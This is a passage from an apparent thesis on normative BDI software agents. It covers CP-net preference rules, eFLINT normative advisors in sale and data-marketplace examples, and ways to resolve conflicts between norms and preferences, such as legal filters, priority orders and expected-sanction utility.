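A program can also infer preferences from comparisons, which are easier to make. In *Feedback-Guided Intention Scheduling for BDI Agents*, Dann, Thangarajah and Li (2023) used simple comparison questions to learn how a user wanted an agent to schedule its intentions. In tests with a simulated user, their method outperformed earlier ones even with few questions and some wrong answers. Real users also preferred its schedules.

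### Preferences as an ordering

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, ranks options without numbers. It describes each option by its attributes, such as soup, main course and wine, and contains statements of the form

*u* : *x* ≻ *x*′,

which means "given *u*, *x* is preferred to *x*′, all else equal". Here *x* and *x*′ are two values of the same attribute, and *u* fixes the values of the attributes on which this preference depends, called its parents. If *s* is any assignment of values to the remaining attributes, the option *sux* ranks above *sux*′. The words "all else equal" make this a modest claim. Someone who prefers French restaurants to Italian ones in this sense has not agreed to pay ten times as much for French food.

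A dinner example by Boutilier and colleagues has three attributes:

- Main course: meat ≻ fish.
- Soup: with meat, fish soup ≻ vegetable soup; with fish, vegetable soup ≻ fish soup. The diner does not want two fish courses.
- Wine: with fish soup, white ≻ red; with vegetable soup, red ≻ white.

To find the best dinner, a program starts with the attribute that has no parents and works downwards, choosing meat, then fish soup, then white wine. This takes one step per attribute, however many combinations there are. It also works if some values are already fixed. If the kitchen has run out of meat, the best dinner is fish with vegetable soup and red wine.

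Comparing two given options *o* and *o*′ is harder, and there are two ways to do it.

- A dominance query asks whether *o* ranks above *o*′ in every ranking that satisfies the statements. If so, *o* dominates *o*′.
- An ordering query asks whether *o* ranks above *o*′ in at least one such ranking. A positive answer means only that the statements do not rule this order out.

A program can prove dominance by a chain of improving flips, each of which changes one attribute for the better according to one statement. For example, a dinner of vegetable soup, meat and white wine becomes the best dinner after one improving flip, from vegetable soup to fish soup, so the best dinner dominates the original.

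Another comparison is between the same meat dinner and a dinner of vegetable soup, fish and red wine. The meat dinner has the wrong soup and wine. The fish dinner has only the wrong main course, but that preference has higher priority because the others depend on it. The statements do not determine whether two minor faults outweigh a major one. Neither dinner dominates the other, so the answer to both ordering queries is yes.

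The weaker query takes much less computation. In an acyclic net, where no attribute depends on itself through other attributes, a program can confirm at least one of the two possible orders in time proportional to the number of attributes. According to *CP-nets*, this is enough to sort a list of products for a customer. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) proved that dominance queries over general nets are PSPACE-complete, which places them among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Computer scientists know of no fast general method for such problems.

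### Preference rules in a BDI program

A BDI agent can receive an abstract goal, which leaves blanks to fill in, such as "order a meal" without saying which meal. Languages in the AgentSpeak(L) family allow such goals, but by default the agent takes the first option it finds. Mohajeri Parizi adds preference rules to ASC2 so that the agent fills the blanks with the option it prefers. The method first appeared in a paper by Mohajeriparizi, Sileno and van Engers (2022), *Preference-Based Goal Refinement in BDI Agents*. A rule has the form

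*G* ≻ *G*′ ← *C*,

where *G* and *G*′ are two ways of filling in the same goal or fact. *C* is the activation condition, and the rule applies only while *C* follows from the agent's beliefs. For example:

```
meal(S, fish, W) >> meal(S, meat, W) :- at(french).
```

The symbol `>>` means "is preferred to" and `:-` means "if". The soup S and the wine W appear on both sides, so they must be the same in both meals, as "all else equal" requires. Replacing both occurrences of S with an underscore would extend the preference to meals with different soups. Statements that hold "regardless of" some attribute come from CP-theories, an extension of CP-nets.

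The household robot from the thesis uses the following rules, among others.

| Rule | Active when | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot is in the Italian restaurant | Meat over fish as the main course |
| 2 | The robot is in the French restaurant | Fish over meat as the main course |
| 3 | Always | With meat, fish soup over vegetable soup |
| 4 | Always | With fish, vegetable soup over fish soup |
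| 5 | Always | With vegetable soup, red wine over any other drink |
| 6 | Always | With fish soup, white wine over any other drink |
| 7 | One meal ranks above another | Ordering the better meal over ordering the worse one |
| 8 | The robot is in a restaurant | Ordering there over ordering elsewhere, whatever the meal |

Suppose the robot is in the French restaurant and receives the goal of going to a restaurant and ordering a meal, with neither the restaurant nor the meal specified.

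1. **Restaurant.** The robot can walk to the Italian restaurant or order where it is. Rule 8 favours staying.
2. **Candidates.** Two soups, two main courses and two wines make eight possible meals.
3. **Main course.** Under rule 2, each of the four meals with meat loses to the same meal with fish. Four meals remain.
4. **Soup.** Under rule 4, the two remaining meals with fish soup lose to those with vegetable soup. Two remain.
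5. **Wine.** Under rule 5, red beats white. The last meal is vegetable soup, fish and red wine.
6. **Check.** Only rule 1 could favour meat over fish here, and it is inactive. Rules 4 and 5 favour the soup and wine that this meal already has. No other meal beats it, so it is undominated.

Rule 7 applies this ranking of meals to orders, and the abstract goal becomes the concrete goal of ordering vegetable soup, fish and red wine. The actual program compares every pair of meals and keeps any meal that no other meal beats, which gives the same result as going course by course. Without the preference rules, the robot would have walked to the Italian restaurant and ordered white wine with its fish, because those options come first in its program.

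In the Italian restaurant, rule 1 is active instead of rule 2, and the best meal is fish soup, meat and white wine. At home neither rule is active, so both of these meals are undominated. A user can also specify part of the goal. If the robot is at home and the user asks for meat, a ninth rule sends it to the Italian restaurant, and the other rules then determine the soup and wine.

*Preference-based reasoning in BDI Agent Systems* (2016) presents an earlier method that uses a BDI agent's preferences to choose between plans and order subgoals. Its case study is a holiday travel agent. Mohajeriparizi and colleagues note that this method and several others require the programmer to annotate the agent's program with the effects of its plans or actions. Their own rules need no annotations because they compare the values that fill the goal's blanks.

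### Using a number in an ordering rule

An activation condition can include arithmetic, so a builder can use numerical values in an ordering rule:

```
choose(A) >> choose(B) :- value(A, V) && value(B, W) && V > W.
```

The agent prefers option A to option B if A has the higher expected value. The program calculates that value beforehand, in the same way as expected utility. The two suppliers score 4.8 and 5, so the rule selects the one with 5, which always delivers late. Mohajeri Parizi uses a rule of this kind to rank lawful military targets.

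The numeric rule ignores how much two scores differ, which causes problems when the builder adds another preference. Suppose the buyer also prefers local suppliers, and the local one scores 4.8. The numeric rule already ranks every pair of suppliers with different scores, so a locality rule can only agree with it or contradict it. Here the numeric rule prefers the other supplier and the locality rule prefers the local one, so each supplier beats the other and both are dominated. The builder can apply the locality rule only to suppliers with equal scores, or add the advantage of being local to the score.

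### Contradictions, cycles and missing options

A mistake in the agent's beliefs can also make rules contradict each other. If the robot moves from the Italian to the French restaurant and its program fails to delete the old location, rules 1 and 2 are both active. Every fish meal then loses to a meat meal, and every meat meal to a fish meal, so no meal is undominated. The agent goes back to taking the first option, which is vegetable soup, fish and white wine. The wine is wrong under rule 5, even though no other rule conflicts with that rule. The only symptom is a slightly odd order, so the builder should log every search that finds no undominated option.

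Preferences that sound sensible can form a cycle. Suppose a diner doesn't mind whether the main course is meat or fish, but wants red wine with meat and white wine with fish. A builder might encode this as indifference between the main courses, all else equal, plus two statements about wine. Meat with red then ranks above meat with white, which is as good as fish with white. Fish with white ranks above fish with red, which is as good as meat with red, so meat with red ranks above itself. *CP-nets* contains an abstract version of this example and suggests treating the two attributes as one, here a combined choice of dish and wine. In ASC2, where all preferences are strict, the builder can leave meat and fish unranked.

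Attributes that depend on each other do not always cause a contradiction. In an example by Goldsmith and colleagues, the diner prefers red wine with meat and meat with red wine, and likewise white wine with fish and fish with white wine. Both matching dinners are undominated. If the builder reverses the two statements about the dish, so that red wine calls for fish and white wine for meat, the preferences among the four dinners form a cycle, and each dinner is dominated by another. Goldsmith and colleagues also give a net in which some options form a cycle while another option remains undominated. Finding an undominated option therefore does not prove that the rules are consistent, and a log of failed searches will miss some cycles.

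A less obvious fault arises when some combinations are unavailable. Mohajeri Parizi's program compares two options by looking for a single rule that ranks them, and does not chain rules together. This is harmless when every combination is available, because an option at the start of a chain of improvements loses directly to the next one. But suppose the French restaurant serves only two meals: vegetable soup with meat and white wine, and vegetable soup with fish and red wine. The fish meal dominates the meat meal, since changing meat to fish and then white wine to red are both improvements. But the meal in between, with fish and white wine, is not on the menu, and no single rule compares the two meals that are. The program therefore finds both undominated, and the robot may order the meat meal.

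A legal rule that removes options can break a chain in the same way. To avoid this, the program would have to run dominance queries that also pass through unavailable options, which would take much more computation. A numeric rule avoids the problem because it compares every pair of options directly.

### Proofs and tests

The proofs are strongest for ordinary CP-nets. Boutilier and colleagues proved that every acyclic net has at least one ranking that satisfies it, that working down from the parents finds the best option, and that a chain of improving flips shows that one option dominates another. These results assume that preferences do not change and that each action's outcome is certain.

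The argument for the BDI version is weaker. To show that preference rules can represent CP-net and CP-theory statements, Mohajeriparizi and colleagues work through a case with four attributes and say that induction extends the result to any number. The argument covers only rules that are always active, and by their own account only rules 3 and 4 in the meal example are pure CP-theory statements. The result for the French restaurant still holds because, while the robot stays there and the menu has only two wines, the active meal rules are equivalent to an acyclic CP-net, so the older theorems apply.

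An arbitrary set of conditional rules has no comparable protection. The definitions assume that the rules contain no cycle, but the program does not check this. Goldsmith and colleagues proved that testing consistency is PSPACE-complete even for general CP-nets without activation conditions. Mohajeri Parizi acknowledges that a designer can't easily check many of the conditional rules before the agent runs, and accepts this in return for their flexibility.

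The running time is also proven to be at most proportional to the number of rules times the square of the number of options. Mohajeriparizi and colleagues note that this matches the time needed to sort options with a CP-net. But finding only the best option in an acyclic CP-net takes far less computation. With ten attributes of two values each, the BDI program may have to compare about a million pairs, while a CP-net needs ten steps. The evidence for the full method, including activation conditions and numeric rules, is limited to worked examples and a proof-of-concept program. A builder using it should test the rules under every combination of conditions that can occur together, and with some options missing from the menu.

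## Connecting the agent to a normative advisor

An agent with preferences and a file of encoded rules still needs to find out, as it runs, which duties it currently has. In *A Modular Architecture for Integrating Normative Advisors in MAS* (multi-agent systems), Mohajeri Parizi, van Binsbergen and colleagues (2022) proposed the normative advisor for this purpose. They built a working version from ASC2 and eFLINT, and Mohajeri Parizi later applied it to a model of a data marketplace.

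### Inside the advisor

The advisor is itself a BDI agent written in ASC2. An ordinary ASC2 agent keeps its beliefs in a database that works like the logic language Prolog. The advisor instead has an eFLINT interpreter loaded with one set of norms, so the institutional state takes the place of beliefs. The conditions of the advisor's plans refer to that state and can test whether a duty exists, whether someone has violated a duty, or whether an act is available, which eFLINT calls "enabled".

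A Prolog database derives conclusions only when queried. eFLINT also derives the consequences of each update immediately, and the advisor can react to them. A full cycle between agent and advisor has six steps.

1. **Report.** The agent observes an event, or acts, and sends the advisor a message.
2. **Qualification.** Either the agent's script or the norms determine which legal act the event amounts to.
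3. **Update.** The interpreter applies the effects of that act to the institutional state.
4. **Derived events.** The update can create or end a duty, enable or disable an act, or produce a violation. Each change returns to the advisor as an event, which may trigger one of its plans and lead to further updates.
5. **Message.** The advisor's script determines which changes the agent hears about. The basic script passes on only new and ended duties.
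6. **Choice.** The agent's own plans determine whether it complies, ignores the message or deliberately breaks the rule.

The basic script handles a reported act with two plans:

```
+!perform(A) : enabled(A) => #perform(A).
+!perform(A) => #tell(Parent, failed(A)).
```

If the act is enabled, the first plan passes it to the interpreter. Otherwise, the second plan informs the agent (the advisor's "parent") that the act failed, and the record doesn't change. The script uses the same test when the agent asks whether an act is permitted, so it treats a missing power as a prohibition. Mohajeri Parizi compares this to access control and notes that other systems distinguish a missing power from a prohibition.

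This design choice works well if the advisor's answer determines whether the act goes ahead, but badly for acts that have already happened. If the priest from the earlier example marries the couple against his church's orders and an agent reports the wedding, the advisor replies that the act failed and records neither the marriage nor the breach. eFLINT alone would record both. A builder who needs a record of violations should pass every real event to the interpreter and store powers and permissions as separate facts.

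### A purchase, message by message

The buyer in Mohajeri Parizi's sale example needs a book, considers 5 a fair price and has 10 to spend. The table calls the buyer Ben and the seller Ann. Ben's first goal starts an advisor loaded with the sale contract, and the advisor starts its own eFLINT server. The contract has the same four acts and two duties as the bicycle sale above.

| | Message | Result |
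|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann to Ben: the book for 5 | Ben's script classifies the message as an offer |
| 2 | Ben to advisor: Ann has made an offer | The act of accepting becomes available to Ben |
| 3 | Ben to Ann: accepted | Ben sends this after checking need, price and money, and notes it as pending |
| 4 | Ann to Ben: acknowledged | Ben deletes the pending note |
| 5 | Ben to advisor: Ben has accepted | The record gains a duty to pay and a duty to deliver |
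| 6 | Advisor to Ben: Ann must deliver the book | Ben stores an expected delivery |
| 7 | Advisor to Ben: Ben must pay 5 | Ben adopts the goal of paying |
| 8 | Ben to Ann: 5 | Ann has the money, but Ben's record still shows the debt |
| 9 | Ben to advisor: Ben has paid | The duty to pay ends, and the advisor withdraws message 7 |
| 10 | Ann to Ben: the book | The delivery matches the expected one |
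| 11 | Ben to advisor: Ann has delivered | The duty to deliver ends, and the advisor withdraws message 6 |

Message 5 in the printed script mistakenly has `Buyer` where the seller's name should be. The table gives the intended message.

Ben pays because the script contains a plan that turns a duty to pay into a goal. The advisor cannot make him pay, and a programmer could omit the plan or attach conditions to it. The thesis does not provide a plan for a buyer who has run out of money. Such a buyer might borrow, return the book or ask another agent to pay. Some of these solutions also require changes to the contract, which has no act that lets a third party pay.

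Ben can also consult the advisor before accepting. Unlike a real purchase, a change to the institutional state is reversible, so the agent can enter the acceptance as a hypothesis, see which duties would follow, and restore the earlier state. It can correct a mistaken report in the same way.

### Turning events into legal acts

The wait between messages 3 and 5 reflects a legal judgement about when an acceptance takes effect. Ben's script reports the acceptance only once Ann has acknowledged it, rather than when the script sends it. The contract file contains no rule on this, so the programmer has settled the question in the agent's script, where a lawyer who reviews only the eFLINT code will not see it.

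Payment by bank transfer shows the choice between the two places more clearly. In the first version, a bank's agent notifies the seller of incoming money. The seller's script works out which buyer and item the money belongs to, and reports a payment to the advisor. In the second version, the script reports only the transfer, and the norms classify it. For the bicycle contract, the rule could be:

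```
Placeholder payer For person
Placeholder payee For person

Event transfer-completed
  Related to payer, payee, item, price
  Syncs with pay(payer, payee, item, price)
    When duty-to-pay(payer, payee, item, price)
```

A completed transfer now triggers the act of paying, with all its effects, if the payer owes that sum for that item. The bank would have to specify the item, for example from the transfer's reference field.

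Mohajeri Parizi's own rule is looser. Any transfer from a buyer to a seller counts as a payment, and neither the payment nor the duty to pay specifies an item. This makes transfers easy to match, but it causes a problem with repeat orders because the institutional state cannot contain the same fact twice. If a buyer orders two different books from one seller at 5 each, the orders create a single duty to pay 5, which one transfer discharges. Naming the item solves this case, but two copies of the same book would still need an order number.

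Rules that lawyers should check, or that many agents share, belong in the norms. The agent's script is the better place for judgements that depend on something only the agent can observe, such as whether a parcel contains the right book.

### Changing the rules at run time

An agent can replace its rules without stopping, in three ways.

- It can start an advisor with the new rules and shut down the old one.
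- It can change its own script or the advisor's, for example to treat a new kind of message as an acceptance. The institutional state stays in place.
- It can send the advisor an amendment. The contract in the thesis has no deadline for payment, and a fragment such as `Extend Duty duty-to-pay Violated when payment-overdue()` adds one while the sale is in progress.

The first method needs the most care because a new advisor starts with an empty record. If Ben switches advisors between messages 7 and 9, the new one has no record of the debt to Ann. The builder has to copy the open duties across or keep the old advisor until the last transaction under the old rules is complete. Keeping the old advisor also suits an abrogated norm, which still governs earlier events.

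None of these methods checks whether the agent has the authority to change the rules. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished primary rules, which tell people how to act, from secondary rules, which determine how primary rules are made and changed. Mohajeri Parizi notes that eFLINT, like most such languages, deals mainly with primary rules, and presents run-time changes as only a starting point. Without secondary rules, Ben could change the rules to remove the duty to pay. The real debt would remain, but Ben's advisor would no longer report it.

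### A data marketplace with four advisors

Both parties to the sale can observe all of its steps. In the marketplace model, four participants each see only part of what happens. David wants a result that takes two algorithms and a data set to produce. Alice owns the algorithms and Bob owns the data, and they do not trust each other with them. Both trust Charlie, who also has the computers. They agree on three steps:

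1. Bob sends the data to Charlie, and Alice sends Charlie the first algorithm.
2. Charlie runs the algorithm on the data and sends the intermediate result to Alice.
3. Alice runs the second algorithm on that result and sends the final result to David.

Mohajeri Parizi gives each participant a personal advisor, loaded with that participant's part of the contract. This part lists what the participant owes others and what they owe in return, so participants monitor only their own partners. A central coordinator would have to observe every action and take account of internal policies that the participants may want to keep private. All four agents run the same script, as do the four advisors, so a designer can set up a different collaboration by writing new contracts, without changing the agents.

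David's advisor shows from the start that Alice owes him the final result, but Alice's advisor shows no such duty until Charlie's intermediate result has arrived and she has computed the final one from it. The records differ even though nobody has missed a message, because David's file creates the duty when the contract begins, while Alice's file makes it depend on the earlier steps.

Suppose Bob never sends the data. David's record shows a duty owed by Alice. Alice's record doesn't show that duty, but it shows that Charlie owes the intermediate result, because Alice's file creates that expectation as soon as Alice has sent the algorithm. Charlie's record shows only that Bob owes the data. Each creditor's record identifies only the previous party in the chain, so an auditor has to combine the records to trace the failure to Bob. No advisor reports a violation, because the duties in this model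 have no deadlines.

The agreement determines whom David can hold accountable. If it makes each participant responsible for a step only after the earlier steps are complete, Alice is not at fault, and David needs the other participants' logs to find out who is. David's file is then wrong because it omits this condition. If Alice instead promised the result regardless of what the others do, David has a claim against her and doesn't need to monitor anyone else. In this case, her file needs correcting.

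Mohajeri Parizi considers such differences neither good nor bad in themselves, but argues that designers must know about them. The thesis plots when each duty begins and ends in each participant's record. A designer who draws this plot before the marketplace opens can ask the parties which version they meant, which is much easier than settling the question after a failure.

A shared advisor would remove the disagreement by keeping a single record, but all participants would then have to report to it and accept its interpretation of the contract. Shared and personal advisors can also coexist. For example, a market authority can run its own advisor and respond to violations first with a warning and later with a ban, while the traders keep their personal advisors.

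Personal advisors also let participants follow stricter norms than the market's. A buyer can insist on receiving goods before paying without breaking any rule, if the contract allows either order. However, if the seller insists on payment first, both will wait, and neither will ever be in breach if the contract has no deadlines.

### Norms in the agent's own reasoning

Mohajeri Parizi's design leaves the BDI decision cycle unchanged. Criado, Argente and colleagues instead extend the agent's mind in *Towards a Normative BDI Architecture for Norm Compliance*. They criticise the older BOID architecture because it covers only obligations, which the programmer fixes in advance. In theirs, one component collects norms from messages and from other agents' behaviour, and gives each norm a number between 0 and 1, such as the reputation of the agent that passed it on. A second component holds the norms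 that currently apply and selects which to obey.

The selection relies on coherence. The program builds a graph connecting norms, beliefs and desires, and gives each connection a weight between −1 and 1, positive if the two items support each other and negative if they clash. It then divides the items into an accepted and a rejected group so that the satisfied connections have the highest total weight. Accepted norms produce new desires, which influence the choice of plan. This gives the agent a general method for deciding whether to comply, whereas the advisor architecture leaves that method to the programmer. But because desires and norms enter the same calculation, a new desire can change which norms the agent obeys, and a reviewer can't examine the legal part separately.

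In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues turn each norm into a goal with three plans: break the norm, comply with it, or carry on because it does not apply. In their example, an agent takes the train to work and needs a ticket. The complying plan buys one at a cost of 1. The violating plan takes no action and has an expected fine of 1.5. An agent that counts spending on public services at half its cost buys the ticket, and an agent that counts it at double travels without one.

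The programmer has to work out where each norm belongs in the agent's plans. This is laborious, but it ensures that the agent buys the ticket while it still can. An advisor that reports the duty after boarding would be too late. The method also runs in existing agent languages without modification. Winikoff and colleagues leave measuring its running time for future work, along with adding norms while the agent runs, which an advisor already allows.

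### Governors, sensors and backpacks

An ethical governor is a component that vets or selects an agent's actions on ethical grounds. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) proposed a governor in which an arbiter draws on several "evidential reasoners", such as one for safety and one for privacy. Suppose a care robot hears a noise from a resident's bedroom. The safety reasoner recommends going in, with a score of 3, and the privacy reasoner recommends staying out, with a score of 4. If the arbiter multiplies safety scores by 1.5, going in scores 4.5, and the arbiter chooses it over staying out.

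Such a governor returns a choice when the agent has a decision to make. It keeps no record of who owes what, so it could not alert a buyer to a debt that falls due a week after the purchase. An advisor can give that alert, but it does not choose between actions. A builder who needs both functions could have several advisors supply evidence to one arbiter. Two related designs are the Jiminy advisor, which uses formal argument to settle disagreements between stakeholders, and the normative supervisor, which filters the actions of an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

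*Deontic Sensors* (Padget, De Vos and Page, 2018) offers norm reasoning as a web service. The agents' platform reports their actions to the service, which returns the legal interpretation to the agents as a perception, alongside what they see and hear. An agent may perceive that an action is permitted, prohibited or obligatory, possibly with a deadline. In the test example, an agent needs permits from two institutions. It perceives two prohibitions, obtains one permit, perceives that one prohibition remains, obtains the second permit and acts. The service observes but does not enforce. An agent that was not designed for norms can ignore these perceptions, and any platform that can use the web can connect to the service.

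Garcia-Bohigues, Cordova and colleagues (2024) designed a personal add-on called a "normative backpack" for agents on the SPADE platform, described in *Towards a Distributed Platform for Normative Reasoning and Value Alignment*. An agent receives the backpack when it registers and consults it before acting. The backpack returns the penalties and rewards attached to the action, and the agent then decides whether to act. The 2024 version handles only prohibitions and permissions, so it could warn Ben about a forbidden purchase but could not represent the duty to pay for a lawful one.

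### Modularity and speed

Separating the advisor from the agent makes both easier to replace. In the marketplace model, for example, a single script serves four different roles. But the two still need a common vocabulary. If an amended contract renames an act or adds a detail to it, the agent's old reports no longer match it. If the contract introduces a new kind of duty, such as issuing an invoice, the agent will receive the message but have no plan for it. The marketplace agents avoid this problem because their contracts contain only two kinds of duty, sending and computing. Padget and colleagues state that their web service does not solve the problem of shared meaning either.

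The advisor runs in parallel with the agent, so the agent can keep working while the interpreter updates the record. The agent has to wait only when it needs the answer to a question. How long it waits depends on the size of the rulebook. The original eFLINT interpreter, on which these advisors run, took an average of 0.4 seconds per statement with the rules of the Dutch data exchange. That is acceptable for buying a book but far too slow for steering a car. Dennis and Fisher argue that ethical reasoning must often work in real time, and the same applies to legal reasoning about physical actions. Giving each advisor a small part of the rules, as in the marketplace, should shorten the wait.

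Querying a remote server also adds delay. Padget and colleagues sent queries from a laptop to a server over a wide-area network and averaged 100 runs. A batch of 250 queries took only 6.4 times as long as a batch of two, which suggests that communication takes up most of the time for a small batch. They report the larger batch's time as 3.49 milliseconds, which is implausibly fast for such a network, so the true unit is probably seconds.

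A quick answer can also go out of date. Ann could withdraw the offer after the advisor replies that Ben may accept it but before he does so. Ben's script protects against this by waiting for an acknowledgement.

### Missed and false reports

The advisor depends on the agent's reports, and the buyer's script can fail to send one in two ways. In one case, Ben reports a delivery only if its sender matches the expected seller. If Ann uses a courier and the delivery notice names the courier, Ben's plan for reporting the delivery does not apply. Ben then has the book, but Ben's advisor still shows that Ann owes it.

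The other fault is that Ben stores the expected delivery only after message 6. If Ann sells an electronic book and sends it with the acknowledgement, the book can arrive before that message. The plan does not apply then either, and no later step checks the delivery again. A more robust script would store every unmatched delivery and compare it with each new duty.

A missing acknowledgement has worse consequences. Suppose Ann receives the acceptance and reports it to her advisor, but her acknowledgement to Ben gets lost. Ann's record then contains two duties and Ben's contains none. Ann delivers the book and waits for the money, while Ben has no goal of paying. The agents could detect the problem by regularly exchanging lists of open duties.

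Deliberate misreporting does less harm with personal advisors than with a shared one. If Ben falsely tells his personal advisor that he has made a payment, the debt disappears only from his record, and Ann's advisor still shows it. The same report to a shared advisor would cancel the debt for everyone. A shared advisor should therefore accept reports of payment only from the recipient or the bank. Deontic sensors offer another safeguard because the platform reports the agents' actions, so agents cannot leave any out. However, the platform can report only what happens on it, so it would miss a cash payment.

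eFLINT provides some protection against gaps. By default, it treats any fact that nobody has reported as false, so an unreported delivery counts as no delivery. A programmer can instead declare a type of fact as open. If a rule depends on an open fact with no reported value, the interpreter stops, leaves the record unchanged and returns an error. The agent can then look for the missing information, for example by asking the courier, before it accuses Ann of a breach.

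## Choosing when a rule and a preference conflict

Once an advisor has reported that the agent's preferred option is unlawful, the agent's own program has to settle the choice. It can discard unlawful options, follow a fixed order of motives, count penalties as costs, or look for the least serious violation. An invented example shows where these methods part ways. A delivery robot has three options, and its owner has put a value on each:

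- Take a shortcut through a pedestrian zone, worth 10. Traffic law forbids this.
- Take the road, worth 6. This is slower but lawful.
- Wait at the depot until tomorrow, worth 2. This saves battery power but breaches the delivery contract.

On some days a fallen tree blocks the road, and only the shortcut and waiting remain.

### The legal filter

Let U(*a*) be the value of option *a* and V(*a*) the set of rules it breaks. A legal filter chooses the option with

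the highest U(*a*) among all *a* for which V(*a*) = ∅.

The filter removes the shortcut and waiting, so the robot takes the road. It would do the same if the shortcut were worth 10,000. The main argument for the filter is that no preference, however strong or badly written, can make the agent choose an unlawful act. A reviewer can also check the legal part without looking at the preferences. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes two BDI architectures that work this way. NoA excludes actions that violate the agent's adopted norms, and NBDI selects only desires that comply with them. The humanitarian-law model in the next section also uses a filter.

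A filter that checks only an agent's actions misses breaches by omission, such as failing to deliver a parcel by its deadline. The filter can reject waiting only if it predicts that the parcel will be late.

When the tree blocks the road, every option breaks a rule, so the filter returns nothing. The programmer still has to decide what the robot does in that case. A robot that simply stops has in effect chosen to wait, which breaches the contract, without comparing the two violations.

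The filter is also all-or-nothing. In *Reasoning with Agent Preferences in Normative Multi-agent Systems*, Jiang, Thangarajah and colleagues (2014) instead label plans as fully compliant, sub-ideal or non-compliant. They report this label separately from a preference score, where a lower number means a more satisfied agent. In their example, three employees plan a group trip. Alice scores 25 for a non-compliant plan and 30 for a fully compliant one, so she picks the non-compliant plan if she is selfish and the compliant one if she is norm-aware. For the group as a whole, they recommend a sub-ideal plan that a strict filter would have rejected, in which one employee runs up an extra cost and pays it. Its scores add up to 80, against 218 for the fully compliant plan.

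### A fixed order of motives

The BOID architecture is named after beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001), in *The BOID Architecture*, proposed it for agents whose main difficulty is that their motives conflict. Each of the four components is a set of rules of the form "if *a*, then *b*", and a function ρ gives every rule a priority. Dastani and van der Torre (2002), in *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*, set out the procedure:

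1. Start with a set E that contains the agent's observations.
2. Find the applicable rules. A rule is applicable if *a* follows from E and neither *b* nor ¬*b* does.
3. Apply the rule with the highest ρ and add *b* to E.
4. Repeat until no rule is applicable. E now contains the agent's goals.

Beliefs normally come first, since an agent that lets its desires overrule its beliefs is guilty of wishful thinking. That leaves six possible orders for the other three components. A "social" agent ranks obligations above desires, and a "selfish" agent does the reverse. In the paper's example, an agent intends to go to a conference in Washington, where it is obliged to take a cheap room, wants to stay near the venue and believes that it can't do both. The social agent books a cheap room far away and the selfish one an expensive room nearby. (A reader who wants to reproduce this should know that the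 printed priorities belong to the selfish agent, although the text first works through the social one.)

On an open road, the social delivery robot takes the road and the selfish one takes the shortcut. When the tree falls, the conflict is between two obligations, so ranking obligations above desires does not settle it. The builder also has to rank the obligations. If traffic law comes above the contract, the procedure runs as follows:

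1. E contains the observation that the road is blocked.
2. The traffic rule adds "no shortcut".
3. A belief rule adds "no delivery today", because no other route exists.
4. The contract rule would add "deliver today", but E already contains the opposite, so the rule does not apply.
5. Another term of the contract obliges the robot to tell the customer if it will not deliver. This contrary-to-duty obligation now applies, and E gains "tell the customer".

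The robot waits and sends a message. If the priority of the two obligations is reversed, it takes the shortcut and has nothing to report to the customer. If the obligations have equal priority, the procedure returns both results and a separate component has to select one.

Broersen and colleagues have the agent work out the whole result before it commits itself, because comparing only the conflicting tasks can miss an important consequence. In their example, Al has promised incompatible tasks to Bob and Chris, and must tell Bob if he is not going to do Bob's. The task may be trivial, but failing to tell Bob would ruin Al's reputation.

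A fixed order needs no numbers and is easy to understand, but it ignores how much is at stake. In *Deciding between Conflicting Influences*, Jensen objects that even a selfish agent who would rather stay at home should go to work if it would otherwise be fired. Jensen instead proposes that the agent identify the options it most prefers (Pref) and those with the most tolerable expected consequences (Tol). It then chooses from the options in both sets (Pref ∩ Tol), or from Tol if there are none. Under this method, the selfish agent goes to work because staying at home would get it fired.

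Research on self-driving vehicles has produced a graded version of the fixed order, called a rulebook. As defined in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), each rule *r* measures how badly a course of action violates it, with 0 for no violation. Option *x* is at least as good as option *y* if

for every rule *r* with *r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*), there is a higher-priority rule *r*′ with *r*′(*x*) < *r*′(*y*).

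*x* may do worse on one rule only if it does better on a more important one. In *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), for example, avoiding collisions takes priority over using the turn signals correctly. Some pairs of rules can remain unranked.

A rulebook that ranks traffic law above the contract also makes the robot wait at the blocked road. But under a strict priority, even a tiny difference on a higher rule outweighs any difference on a lower one. Suppose the top rule measures the probability of a traffic violation. Every drive carries some small risk and waiting carries none, so the robot would never leave the depot, whatever the contract requires. A builder can avoid this by counting any risk below a threshold as zero, but somebody has to choose the threshold.

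### Subtracting the expected sanction

An agent can also treat the law as a price list. If *p* is the probability of detection and *F* the fine, the value of an unlawful option becomes

EU(*a*) = U(*a*) − *p* · *F*.

Suppose the fine for the shortcut is 3 and the police detect half of all violations. The shortcut is then worth 10 − 0.5 × 3 = 8.5, which is more than 6, so the robot breaks the law. Deterring it requires 10 − 0.5*F* < 6, so the fine *F* must exceed 8. In general, the fine must exceed the gain from the violation divided by the probability of detection, *p*. If the police detected only one violation in ten, the fine would have to exceed 40.

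The fine needed to deter the robot also depends on its alternatives. A fine of 10 keeps the robot on the road while the road is open. When the tree blocks the road, the shortcut is worth 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5 and waiting is worth only 2, so the robot takes the shortcut. The fine would now have to exceed 16, and would have to be higher still if the contract penalises late delivery. A legislature cannot adjust the fine for every such change in circumstances.

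Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, apply the same idea to whole plans. The utility of a plan π is

Utility(π) = Σ *v*(*g*) − Σ *c*(*n*),

where the first sum adds the values of the goals that the plan achieves and the second adds the penalties for the norms that it violates. The program generates every plan that achieves at least one goal, including unlawful ones, and keeps those with the highest utility. Shams and colleagues argue that an agent is sometimes better off breaking a norm that would block an important goal or a more important norm. They proved that their implementation finds all and only the solutions of the formal model.

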